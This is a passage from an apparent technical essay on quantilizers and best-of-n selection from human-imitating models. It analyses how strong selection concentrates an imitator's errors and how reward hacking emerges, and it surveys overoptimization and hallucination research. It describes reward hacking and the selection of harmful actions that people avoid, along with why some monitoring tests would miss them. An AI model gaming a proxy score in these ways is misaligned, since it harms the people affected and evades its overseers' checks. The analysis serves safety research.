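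Shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the ranking when every estimate is equally noisy, but it can change the ranking when the noise varies. Suppose an ordinary action scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and an unfamiliar action scores 4 with a noise variance of 4. With the same prior, the ordinary action's score shrinks to 1 and the unfamiliar action's to 0.8, so the ordinary action now ranks higher. Shrinkage can therefore weaken the link between unfamiliarity and high scores.

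Shrinkage works only as well as its prior, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out in its account of Smith and Winkler's method. A hierarchical model helps by learning the prior partly from the estimates themselves. Hu and Tang, for example, estimated how much their rewrites really differed by subtracting the part of the scores' spread that was due to noise. In one check with 16 questions, this kind of shrinkage cut the gap between the winners' average measured advantage and the true figure from 5.0 points to 0.6. Across 151 full runs it removed most of the average overstatement, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained on particular tasks, because all the candidates shared part of the error and comparing them with one another couldn't reveal it.

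The counterpart for an imitator would start with a prior over human probabilities and combine it with the demonstrations. For rare actions, however, the resulting estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an action appears in none of 1,000 demonstrations, and two developers both start from an estimate of one in a thousand. The first holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from 1,000 earlier observations, and the second as if it came from a single one. After seeing the data, the first puts the action's probability at one in 2,000 and the second at one in a million. This 500-fold difference in H(a) makes a 500-fold difference in how much more often than a human the quantilizer may be taking the action, and the demonstrations do little to show which developer is right. The number of actions that appear exactly once gives a reasonable estimate of the total probability of all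 unseen actions, but not of how that total is divided among them.

Shrinkage toward a common average raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones. This does no harm when a value estimate was too low by chance. But if an action's true probability is zero, raising its estimate creates excess mass. Smoothing a language model so that every word gets some probability has this effect.

Even a perfect Bayesian imitator would leave a problem that has no equivalent in Smith and Winkler's setting. Suppose the evidence shows that people take one of two high-scoring actions 2% of the time and never take the other, but both are equally likely to be the one they take. The correct expected probability is then 1% for each, and further shrinkage cannot improve on it. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2% will choose each action half the time. If people never take the other action because it is dangerous,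 the quantilizer will still take it in half of its runs. The two errors in probability cancel out, but their consequences do not, because the action with the overstated probability is the harmful one. This is the main argument for using a pessimistic probability, a deliberately low estimate, instead of the expected one.

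## Why high-scoring actions are often where an imitator is least accurate

Selection makes an imitator's errors more common only if they tend to score higher than its output as a whole. At least five causes could give them higher scores. Arithmetic alone establishes two of these, and a theorem and several experiments support a third. There is less evidence for the other two, and some results from molecular design suggest the opposite.

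### Few demonstrations at the top

When developers train an imitator on N recorded actions, about Nq of those actions fall in the top fraction q of human behaviour. If N is 10,000, a developer who wants to keep the top thousandth has about ten examples of what people do there.

In a record of N demonstrations, an action with probability p appears about Np times, give or take √(Np), so an estimate of p from that count has a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Suppose N is 10,000. If p is 0.01, the action appears about 100 times and the error is about 10%. If p is 0.0001, the action appears once on average and the error is about 100%. There is a 37% chance that it never appears and its estimated probability is zero, a 37% chance that it appears once and the estimate is about right, and a 26% chance that it appears more often and the estimate is at least double the true figure. Reducing the error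 to 10% for this action would take a million demonstrations.

These errors go in both directions and cancel on average, but the excess mass counts only the overestimates. Suppose the top thousandth of human behaviour consists of ten actions with a probability of 0.0001 each, and the rest consists of about a hundred actions with a probability near 1% each. If the imitator copies the recorded frequencies, the expected excess is 4% of the probability of the common actions and 37% of the probability of the rare ones. Errors then make up about 4% of the imitator's output, but about a third of the output of a 0.001-quantilizer.

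In the example, the imitator is less accurate at the top of the ranking because the actions there are individually rare, while the rest are common. That is plausible when the score rewards something few people can do, or something most people refuse to do, such as buying fake reviews. Rarity alone doesn't make the imitator less accurate at the top than at the bottom. The lowest-scoring thousandth of human behaviour also has only ten demonstrations, but a quantilizer discards it.

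Two people almost never write the same 500-word plan, so a neural network has to learn from what different plans have in common instead of counting each one separately. This can make its relative error much smaller than 1/√(Np) for a rare action that resembles common ones, but it can also replace random errors with systematic ones. LeBrun and colleagues found that their language models gave rare sentences too little probability and tended to give ill-formed ones too much. If plans behave like sentences, the imitator underestimates the probability of the rare, high-ranked plans people really write and assigns the missing probability to plans nobody writes.

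### Actions missing from the record

An imitator that copied recorded frequencies would never propose an action that nobody had demonstrated, so it would be wrong about people, who often do new things. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, can be used to estimate how often. The total probability of all actions absent from the record, called the missing mass, is roughly the fraction of demonstrations whose action appears exactly once. This is because a demonstration removed at random from the record is new relative to the remaining ones only if its action appeared once. If 500 of 10,000 demonstrations are one-offs, about 5% of future human actions will be absent from the record.

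Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to explain why language models make up facts. Their theorem concerns calibrated models. Group together all the statements to which a model gives the same probability, and the model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches how often its statements really occur. For a model that is nearly calibrated, they prove that with at least 99% probability over training sets,

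hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last term matters for small records. With 10,000 documents it is 0.07, which swallows a 5% share of one-offs completely. With 100 million it is 0.0007.

The theorem carries over to imitators because it defines facts only by the source distribution. A statement is a fact if its probability there is above zero and a hallucination otherwise, and the framework has no other notion of truth, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. If we replace statements with human actions, a hallucination is an action that the imitator takes but people never do. All the probability that the imitator gives to such actions is excess mass, so the hallucination rate is a lower bound on δ.

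Suppose that people take unrecorded actions 1% of the time, and that 1,000 unrecorded actions look equally plausible from the data, though people take only ten of them. The best a calibrated imitator can do is give each of the 1,000 a probability of 0.001%. The ten actions that people take then get 0.01% in total, and the other 990 get 0.99%. The total for the group is correct, but 99% of it goes to actions that people never take.

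This argument makes strong assumptions: the training data contain no errors and at most one fact per document, the model generates text without a prompt, and nothing in the data makes one unseen fact more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala restrict the claim to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because the model can learn the rule. Human plans fall somewhere in between. A biologist's next step is partly predictable from her aims and training, and partly arbitrary.

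*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier result to prompted models and to models that can answer "I don't know". It turns the language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model then generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier confuses valid statements with random errors. When the facts follow no pattern, this recovers the earlier bound. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

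Kalai and colleagues also describe two models that never err: one always answers "I don't know", and the other repeats a random training document. Neither is much use as a base distribution. The second is close to Carey's method of selecting from recordings, which avoids inhuman actions by excluding new ones. Further training can also reduce hallucination, though it usually makes the model less calibrated, but it is meant to move the model away from the distribution it learned to imitate.

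Das and Srivastava find that miscalibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and true ones are scarce, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone doesn't remove the problem while the model keeps innovating. Developers want an imitator because it proposes plans nobody has recorded, so they can't set its innovation rate to zero.

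Experiments support the link between one-off facts and hallucination, though not its exact size. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models that predict each word from the one before it on 10,000 facts about films, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate of half the share of one-offs is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. In further tests, including some on fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% by making the models overconfident about their training data.

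The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible is probably too pessimistic for most plans. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a "frontier" of unseen candidates that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods there lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate's probability is one half, the expected ratio is one discovery per falsehood, and if it is one tenth, the ratio is one discovery for every nine falsehoods. In tests on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more one-off facts made more real discoveries. So some of the probability an imitator gives to unrecorded actions is correct, because people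 do take such actions.

None of this work shows where in the ranking the invented actions fall. The missing mass is a total over all actions, and it matters for quantilizers only when high-scoring actions are rare. Suppose the top thousandth of human behaviour is spread over a thousand actions, each with a probability of one in a million. A record of 10,000 demonstrations will contain about ten of these actions and miss the other 99%, even if it covers ordinary behaviour almost completely. If one in ten of the imitator's guesses about the top thousandth is something a person would do, and the wrong guesses score as well as the right ones, about nine tenths of a 0.001-quantilizer's output will be error.

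### What log loss leaves unpunished

Training could in principle remove invented actions, but the loss penalizes them only slightly. Suppose 1% of a perfect imitator's actions are replaced with ones that no person would take, so that M = 0.99H + 0.01X, where H is the human distribution and X is any distribution over inhuman actions. Every human action now has 0.99 times its correct probability, so the log loss on each one rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If an action is a plan of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 0.00002 nats per token. A model could offset the whole increase by raising the probability of a single correct token in each plan by 1% of its value.

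Understating the probability of a human action raises the loss more. If people take an action 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a hundredth of the right probability, the average loss rises by about 0.046 nats. If the imitator gives it a millionth of that probability, the loss rises by 0.14 nats. This asymmetry causes the smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

The mixture also raises the loss by the same amount for every X. Training data contain only human actions, so the loss measures how much probability has moved away from those actions, but not where it went. Moving one per cent of the probability to gibberish raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, and so does moving it to brilliant but ruinous plans.

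Log loss limits how much probability an imitator can give to actions people never take. If its average loss is within 0.01 nats per plan of the minimum, that probability is at most about 1%. But 1% is enough to fill the entire output of a 0.01-quantilizer if those actions all rank at the top. To keep them below 10% of a 0.001-quantilizer's output in the same case, their total probability must not exceed 0.0001. To guarantee this from the loss alone, a developer would need an imitator within 0.0001 nats per plan of the minimum, or 0.0000002 nats per token for a 500-token plan. Nobody could verify that, because nobody knows the minimum loss for human plans.

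This is a better explanation of why errors persist after training than of why they score well. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect both. They prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator treats simple behaviour as fairly probable in new situations, and this includes simple ways of getting a high score.

### Unfamiliar inputs that a model rates as likely

So far the imitator has spread a little probability over many unfamiliar things, but some models give unfamiliar things a high probability. In the best-known case, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like the training photographs.

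One explanation for such results requires no error in the model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads will almost never happen, because it is only one sequence and there are an enormous number of mixed ones. Similarly, a very plain image can have a higher likelihood than any particular photograph even though the model would almost never generate it.

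This makes the result weaker evidence against quantilizers. A quantilizer that samples from the model draws each action as often as the model generates it, and in the coin example that frequency is correct. The result is more worrying for a system that treats a high M(a) as proof that an action is normal, since a run of a hundred heads would easily pass that check.

Imitators of robot control show a related fault that does affect samples. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts on tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. For each situation, the network predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. The variance should grow in situations far from any demonstration, where the network has little data, but it collapsed to nearly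 zero there and kept shrinking as training continued. Rudner and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which encourages a network to use its capacity to fit the demonstrations. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, didn't have this fault.

Such an imitator greatly overstates the probability of one more or less arbitrary action in every unfamiliar situation, but its actions there also vary too little for selection to change them much. Suppose an expert's actions in some situation would have a standard deviation of 1, while the imitator's have a standard deviation of 0.1 around a guess that is off by 2. If larger actions score better, the average action in the top thousandth is only 0.34 above the guess, so most of the error is there before any selection. Selection makes the error worse mainly when it chooses whole sequences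 of actions, because it can then favour sequences that lead into unfamiliar situations.

The collapse is also the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues expect from an ideal Bayesian imitator, which spreads its probability more widely in new situations and so gives some to many actions the demonstrator would never take. Real imitators may fail in either way, depending on how their designers build them.

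### Shared blind spots

The remaining cause is that a gap in the training records can affect both the proxy utility U and the imitator M if developers train them on the same records. Suppose the records contain no case of a plan that looks excellent but ends badly, because experienced people recognize such plans and never begin them. Nothing in the records then shows that people avoid the plan or that it fails, so M overstates its probability and U overrates it.

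If shared gaps like this one put a tenth of the imitator's excess mass in the top hundredth of the ranking, a 0.01-quantilizer makes errors ten times as often as the imitator does. Random noise in U on unfamiliar actions can have a similar effect, but averaging several independent scores would reduce that noise. Averaging would not correct a shared gap if every score were trained on the same incomplete records.

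In molecular design, *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (Korkmaz, Izdebski and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained both to generate molecules and to predict their properties, using the same dataset and largely the same parameters for both tasks. The paper presents this sharing as an advantage because it aligns the generator with the predictor, and the method beat its competitors when only a limited number of candidates could be tested. The advantage is probably real where data are plentiful, since the predictor is then most reliable on the molecules the generator usually produces. But where both lack data, their agreement is no evidence of accuracy. Better average results don't show whether the generator and the predictor go wrong on the same molecules, so shared training remains a plausible cause of shared errors that has not been directly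 measured.

### When high scores are common

All five causes weaken if high-scoring actions are common among the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators are experts who take the best-scoring action half the time. A record of 10,000 actions then contains about 5,000 examples of it, the relative error in its probability is about 1%, and any quantilizer with q below about 0.5 takes it every time. The imitator's errors are in lower-ranked actions, which the quantilizer discards. But strong selection then gains nothing over mild selection. And if U ranks some form of cheating above the experts' best work, the top-ranked actions again have no demonstrations, however good the experts are.

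High-scoring proteins can also be highly probable under a learned model. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) examined generators that build a sequence by filling in masked symbols over several steps. Three of its tasks were to improve proteins from the GB1, TrpB and CreiLOV families, scored for binding, catalysis and fluorescence respectively. The study compared each protein's score with its negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the original generator. NLL is higher for less typical sequences. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to −0.74, so higher-scoring proteins tended to be more typical in all three families.

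Korkmaz and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that high-scoring molecules are rare and lie in low-density regions of the reference model, and they use it to explain why reinforcement learning wastes so many samples. This is weaker evidence than a measured correlation, because they state it as background to their method and cite earlier work for the consequences. However, the diffusion study reports something similar for its six small-molecule tasks, where the aim was to bind a given protein. The study attributes this to the very broad range of chemistry that the small-molecule generator covers, which means good binders often lie far from its usual output. Each protein generator, by contrast, covers a single family whose fit members are already close to typical.

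The study's other experiments partly support this explanation. One component of its method rewards the generator for moving away from sequences to which it already assigns high probability. With one of the two fine-tuning methods tested, removing that component cut the final score on small molecules from 0.97 to 0.57, where 1 is roughly the best result among the methods compared, but slightly raised the score on proteins, from 0.94 to 0.97. With the other fine-tuning method, removing it made almost no difference (0.89 to 0.91 on small molecules and 0.87 to 0.84 on proteins). How far a search has to move from its starting model seems to depend on the fine-tuning method as well as the type of molecule.

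The protein correlations are also weaker evidence about selection than they seem. The fitness scores come from a learned predictor, which the study treats as the truth, so the correlations compare one model's output with another's. They also describe whole sets of sequences, and a trend that holds across a set can weaken or reverse in its top thousandth. Most importantly, NLL measures M(a), not M(a)/H(a), so it can't distinguish sequences that are typical under the generator because nature produces many like them from those that are typical because the generator overproduces them. The correlations are evidence against rarity as a cause of error in these families, but they don't measure the error.

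### What decides the sign

The two molecular findings are compatible because whether high scores are rare depends on how the data came about. Members of a protein family resemble one another largely because the features they share work, so typical members will tend to score well on function. A general library of small molecules wasn't assembled to bind one particular protein, so there is no reason to expect typical molecules to score well on binding it. Human demonstrations can resemble either case. If U measures what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, and they were good at it, high scores will be common and the imitator will have been trained on many high-scoring examples. High scores will be rare if U rewards something the demonstrators weren't attempting, or something they could have done but chose not to. Rewarding what they chose not to do is more dangerous, because people often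 hold back to avoid harms that U leaves out.

The rarity of high-scoring actions isn't enough to concentrate an imitator's errors among them, because the errors must also score well. When a weak language model writes gibberish in unfamiliar situations, the gibberish scores poorly and selection removes it. A more capable model writes coherent plans in the same situations, and some of them will score very well. An imitator can therefore improve on every standard test while more of its remaining errors end up at the top of the ranking.

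A developer can check for part of this directly. Let T be the set of actions that score above the quantilizer's cut-off. The imitator gives T a probability of q by construction, and people give it some probability H(T), which is the fraction of human actions that clear the same cut-off. The excess mass inside T is at least q − H(T), so

share of errors in the output ≥ 1 − H(T)/q.

For the restaurant owners at q = 0.04, T contains only fake reviews and H(T) is 0.01, so the formula gives a lower limit of 75%, which is also the exact share of errors. To use the formula on a real imitator, a developer would score a set of human actions held back from training. If 2 of 10,000 human actions reach the cut-off for the imitator's top thousandth, instead of the expected 10, the estimated share of errors is at least 80%. Because the count is so small, H(T) could easily be 0.0005 rather than 0.0002,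 and the lower limit would then be 50%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If ten or more human actions score above the cut-off, the formula gives a lower limit of zero, but the imitator may still have replaced honest high-scoring plans with dishonest ones that score the same. The test also needs more human data as selection gets stronger. Once q falls below 1/N, a set of N human actions should contain fewer than one above the cut-off on average, even if the imitator is perfect, so finding none is almost no evidence that the imitator is wrong.

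## How the damage grows with selection strength

To get from the share of errors to the harm they do, let C be the cost of the worst possible action and ε the average cost of what people do. If no action costs less than 0, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer that selects from an imitator is at most

(ε + δC) / q.

The proof first bounds the expected cost of a single draw from the imitator M. M differs from human behaviour H by moving probability δ onto actions it overstates. In the worst case, this probability moves from actions with cost 0 to actions with cost C, so the expected cost of a draw is at most ε + δC. Taylor's quantilizer theorem then bounds the quantilizer's expected cost at 1/q times this amount. For the restaurant owners, ε is 1, C is 100 and δ is 0.03, so the bound at q = 0.1 is (1 + 3)/0.1 = 40. The 0.1-quantilizer on M buys fake reviews 40% of the time at a cost of 100,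 so its expected cost is 40, equal to the bound.

The second term can be far larger than the first. Suppose people are very careful, with ε = 0.000001C, and the imitator is good, with δ = 0.001. At q = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001C for a perfect imitator and about 0.1C for this one. If the only cost is a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the upper bound on its probability rises from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

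Making the demonstrators a thousand times safer would only lower the bound from 0.1001C to 0.1000001C. The second term depends on how much probability the imitator misplaces and how bad the worst action is, and neither falls when people behave better. The imitator can still mistakenly give probability to an action that careful people never take. For the second term to be as small as the first, the imitator must be more accurate when the demonstrators are safer, because the two terms are equal only when δ = ε/C, which is one in a million here.

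The bound assumes that every error ranks in the top q and does damage C. If only a fraction f of the excess mass ranks there, the bound becomes (ε + fδC)/q. When errors are unrelated to the score, f equals q and the second term stays at δC for any selection strength, so the example's bound is 0.0011C instead of 0.1C. How fast the damage grows therefore depends on how quickly f falls as q shrinks. Since f can't rise as q shrinks, making q ten times smaller raises the share of errors among the selected outputs at most tenfold.

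### Why the upper tails decide

To see how f behaves, suppose that the scores of human actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The imitator reproduces this distribution in 99% of its output, and the other 1% is error. The table gives the share of errors in a quantilizer's output under three assumptions about the errors' scores.

| Scores of the errors | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 |
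|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1): better on average | 7.5% | 32% | 73% | 93% |
| N(−2, 2²): worse on average, but more varied | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 20% |
| N(0, 0.5²): the same on average, but less varied | 0.05% | 0.0002% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Each figure comes from the cut-off score that a fraction q of the imitator's output exceeds. In the first row at q = 0.01, the cut-off is 2.465. Human actions above it make up 0.68% of the imitator's output and errors above it 0.32%, so errors are 32% of what the quantilizer keeps.

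All three imitators have the same δ, so the differences come from the upper tails. In the first row, the odds that an action with score x is an error are e^(2x−2) to 99. Each extra point of score multiplies these odds by about 7.4, and above a score of 3.3 an action is more likely than not to be an error. In the third row, high scores are much rarer among errors than among human actions, so selection removes almost all the errors.

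In the second row, the effect of mild selection poorly predicts the effect of strong selection, as it did for the earlier mix of garbled text and high-scoring errors. Keeping the best half of the output cuts the share of errors from 1% to 0.3%, and the share stays below 1% until the quantilizer keeps only about the top 2%. But at q = 0.00001, errors make up 61% of the output.

If every error does damage C and human actions do none, the first row also gives the expected damage, 0.075C at q = 0.1 and 0.32C at q = 0.01. The bound gives 0.1C and C, which is fairly close at q = 0.1 but about three times too high at q = 0.01.

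The benefits of selection grow much more slowly. With a perfect imitator, the average score in this example is 1.75 at q = 0.1 and 3.37 at q = 0.001, so selecting a hundred times as hard doesn't quite double it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a general limit of this kind in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats away from its base can gain at most σ√(2K) in average true reward. Doubling that limit takes four times as many nats, while 2.3 nats can be enough to multiply the share of errors by ten.

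### What happens when the score is wrong

The closest measurements are of best-of-n selection with errors in the score. Most later work builds on a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called these the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used the smaller models to select responses and measured the gold reward of the responses selected.

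For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base, and α and β depend on the reward model. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and Gao and colleagues used that figure. They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. If the peak is at 1,000 samples, or 5.9 nats, selection loses its entire benefit only at 23.6 nats, or about 50 billion samples. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward fell more slowly. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that replaces βd with β ln d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula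 also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Accuracy can fall much faster. Yu and colleagues found a drop of about eight points on grade-school maths, but on hard reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at 512 samples.

Khalaf and colleagues define a hacking threshold, which for best-of-n is the number of samples beyond which average true reward falls even though the proxy score keeps rising. A small increase in n makes responses ranked above e^(−1/n) more likely to be chosen and those ranked below it less likely. At n = 100 the dividing line is 0.99, so a few more samples help only if responses in the top hundredth are truly better than the ones they displace. At the threshold, the gains and losses cancel. Wrong scores in a small region are enough to create a threshold. In a synthetic test with 60,000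 responses to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. From about 50 samples upwards, a softer form of selection tuned on the true reward achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

They also state a theorem that average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever bounded, non-negative function of rank the true reward is. The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose that a response at rank u has a true reward of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average under best-of-n is then

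n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100),

which climbs to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26 and reaches 0.92 at n = 1,000. The result does hold if true reward has no more than one peak or trough across the ranks. Average true reward then has four possible patterns: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Without that condition, a developer who has found one turning point can't rule out another at a larger n.

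### A competition between tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same four patterns by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one. With very many samples, success depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

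If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). Each group's top score is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean, and setting the two equal gives the approximate number of samples at which incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

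This number is extremely sensitive to the scores. Yano and colleagues report average means and variances for several reward models and problem sets. Putting those averages into the formula gives about 120 samples for one reward model on grade-school maths, and more than 10⁴⁰ for another on harder maths problems answered by a weaker language model. The eventual fall therefore matters in practice only in some settings.

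The data cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses to each pair and scores from six reward models. About 71% of cases met the condition for an eventual fall. Still, overall accuracy with one of the stronger reward models rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Average accuracy over many problems can thus keep rising while selection lowers accuracy on some of them.

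Even where more samples keep helping, the improvement is slow. If someone could always recognize a correct answer, the chance of failure with n samples would be about e^(−np), where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. With p = 0.05 and 100 samples, that is 0.7%. Yano and colleagues find that when an imperfect reward model's scores are normally distributed, with a wider spread for correct answers, failures shrink only as a power of n, apart from factors that change more slowly. The exponent is (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1, where σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations of the scores for correct and wrong answers. If σ_c is 1.2 times σ_w, the exponent is 0.44, and ten times as many samples cut failures by a factor of less than three, ignoring the slower factors.

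They also propose a test for when to stop sampling, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the test fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Sampling stops once the other distribution has the larger spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, the test raised accuracy on the reward-hacking subset from 4.9% to 8.6%, which recovered only part of the loss. It also used 28% fewer samples, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

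### What carries over to errors in the imitator

Much of the mathematics carries over because it depends on how two groups of actions score, not on why one group is bad. If we substitute human actions for correct answers and the imitator's errors for incorrect ones, the three rows of the earlier table are three cases of tail competition. In the first row, the share of errors rises from the start. In the second, it falls and then rises until errors dominate, and in the third, errors disappear. The rank formula also carries over. If we replace the true reward at each rank with the probability that an action at that rank is an error, the average under best-of-n is the share of errors in its output.

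The estimate of n* needs a correction for how rare errors are. For the second row it gives about 7 samples, because it ignores that only 1% of the imitator's output is error. Yano and colleagues also give an equation that uses the size of each group, though they found that it made little difference to the accuracy of their stopping test. For the imitator, it raises the crossover from about 7 samples to about 17,000. In the exact calculation for a quantilizer, errors reach half of the output when 1/q is about 62,600, so even the corrected figure is only a rough guide.

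The stopping test would probably fail on the imitator's most dangerous errors. It assumes that the group with the higher mean is the good one, but in the first row the errors have the higher mean. Both groups in that row also have the same spread, so a correct fit would never lead the developer to stop. A set of 32 samples also contains no errors 72% of the time.

A developer can't use a hacking threshold for the reward to tell when the imitator's errors start to dominate. Khalaf and colleagues find their threshold by scoring a set of responses with a better judge, such as a larger reward model. The judge's scores don't measure how often a person would have written each response. If an inhuman plan really achieves what the judge measures, and its harm lies in something the judge's scores also leave out, the measured reward will keep rising and no threshold will appear. True reward can also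 fall even with a perfect imitator, if the score is wrong about rare human actions.

Gao and colleagues provide a little evidence about which error caused the fall in their experiments. They compared base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both trained on human demonstrations. The larger model started higher and gained less from selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same number of nats for both. They suggest that a larger model may be a better model of human demonstrations. If so, and if imitation errors had caused the fall, the larger model should have peaked later. This points to the reward model as the cause. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and the gold reward doesn't measure whether a response is one that people would write.

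More data reduces both kinds of error at a similar rate. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Under their theory, the nats of selection should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so n can grow in proportion to the comparisons. An imitator's developer who wants a constant number of demonstrations above the cut-off also needs ten times the data for ten times the selection strength. But comparisons can correct inhuman responses directly, because a developer can ask people to compare any responses the model produces, including inhuman ones that were selected. New demonstrations contain only what people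 do, so they correct an inhuman action only indirectly, by drawing probability away from it.

### Repeated rounds

Selection strength also builds up when a developer selects from an imitator, trains a new model on the selected actions, and selects again. A single draw from the original imitator ranks below its u-quantile with probability u, and the best of n draws does so with probability uⁿ. If the new model copies the winners perfectly, the best of m draws from it ranks below that same quantile with probability (uⁿ)ᵐ = uⁿᵐ, the same as for best-of-nm from the original imitator. Three rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,000.

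Quantilizers behave the same way. Three rounds at q = 0.1 keep the top thousandth of the original distribution, and their selection strengths of 2.3 nats each add up to 6.9 nats. In the first row of the earlier table, the share of errors would go from 7.5% to 32% to 73%, even though the developer kept a tenth of the current model's outputs in each round.

Real retraining also adds new errors. If each new model has an excess mass of δ relative to the output it learned from, the cost bound after k rounds is

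ε/qᵏ + δC(1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qᵏ).

With q = 0.1, three rounds and δ = 0.00001, the second term of the bound is 0.0111C. About 90% of it comes from the first imitator's errors, which all three rounds can multiply. Improving the last model in the chain therefore reduces this term much less than improving the first.

These results assume that every round uses the same score. If the rounds use different scores, no action can become more than 1/qᵏ times as probable as it was in the first imitator, apart from new errors. But an error reaches that limit only if it ranks near the top on every score, which is more likely when the scores miss the same kinds of errors.

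Gao and colleagues analyse a different kind of repetition, in which developers collect fresh human judgements and train a new reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. Their formula predicts that splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. They left both assumptions to further research. The gain comes from retraining the reward model before the policy moves too far from the model's training data. Fresh judgements don't make the policy a better imitator, because each new round still starts from the selected output of the last one.

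The human guarantee therefore depends on the total selection since the last model trained only on people, including selection done by someone else. If a company has already trained a chat model on highly rated responses, a developer who draws ten samples from it and keeps the best is selecting from human behaviour with a total strength much greater than ten. A developer who does all the selection in-house can reach a total strength of 100 with one round at q = 0.01 or two rounds at q = 0.1. Both multiply the first imitator's errors by up to 100, but using two rounds also adds a second model's errors and multiplies those by up to ten.

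## Sampling from an imitator and searching through its probabilities

A quantilizer uses the imitator M only as a source of samples, so it can't choose an action that M hasn't produced. Other systems search for high-scoring actions by another method, such as reinforcement learning, and compute M(a) to check that those actions aren't too improbable for a person. Both designs rely on M to keep behaviour human, but a search can find errors that sampling would almost never produce. In 1,000 draws from M, an action with a probability of one in a billion has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

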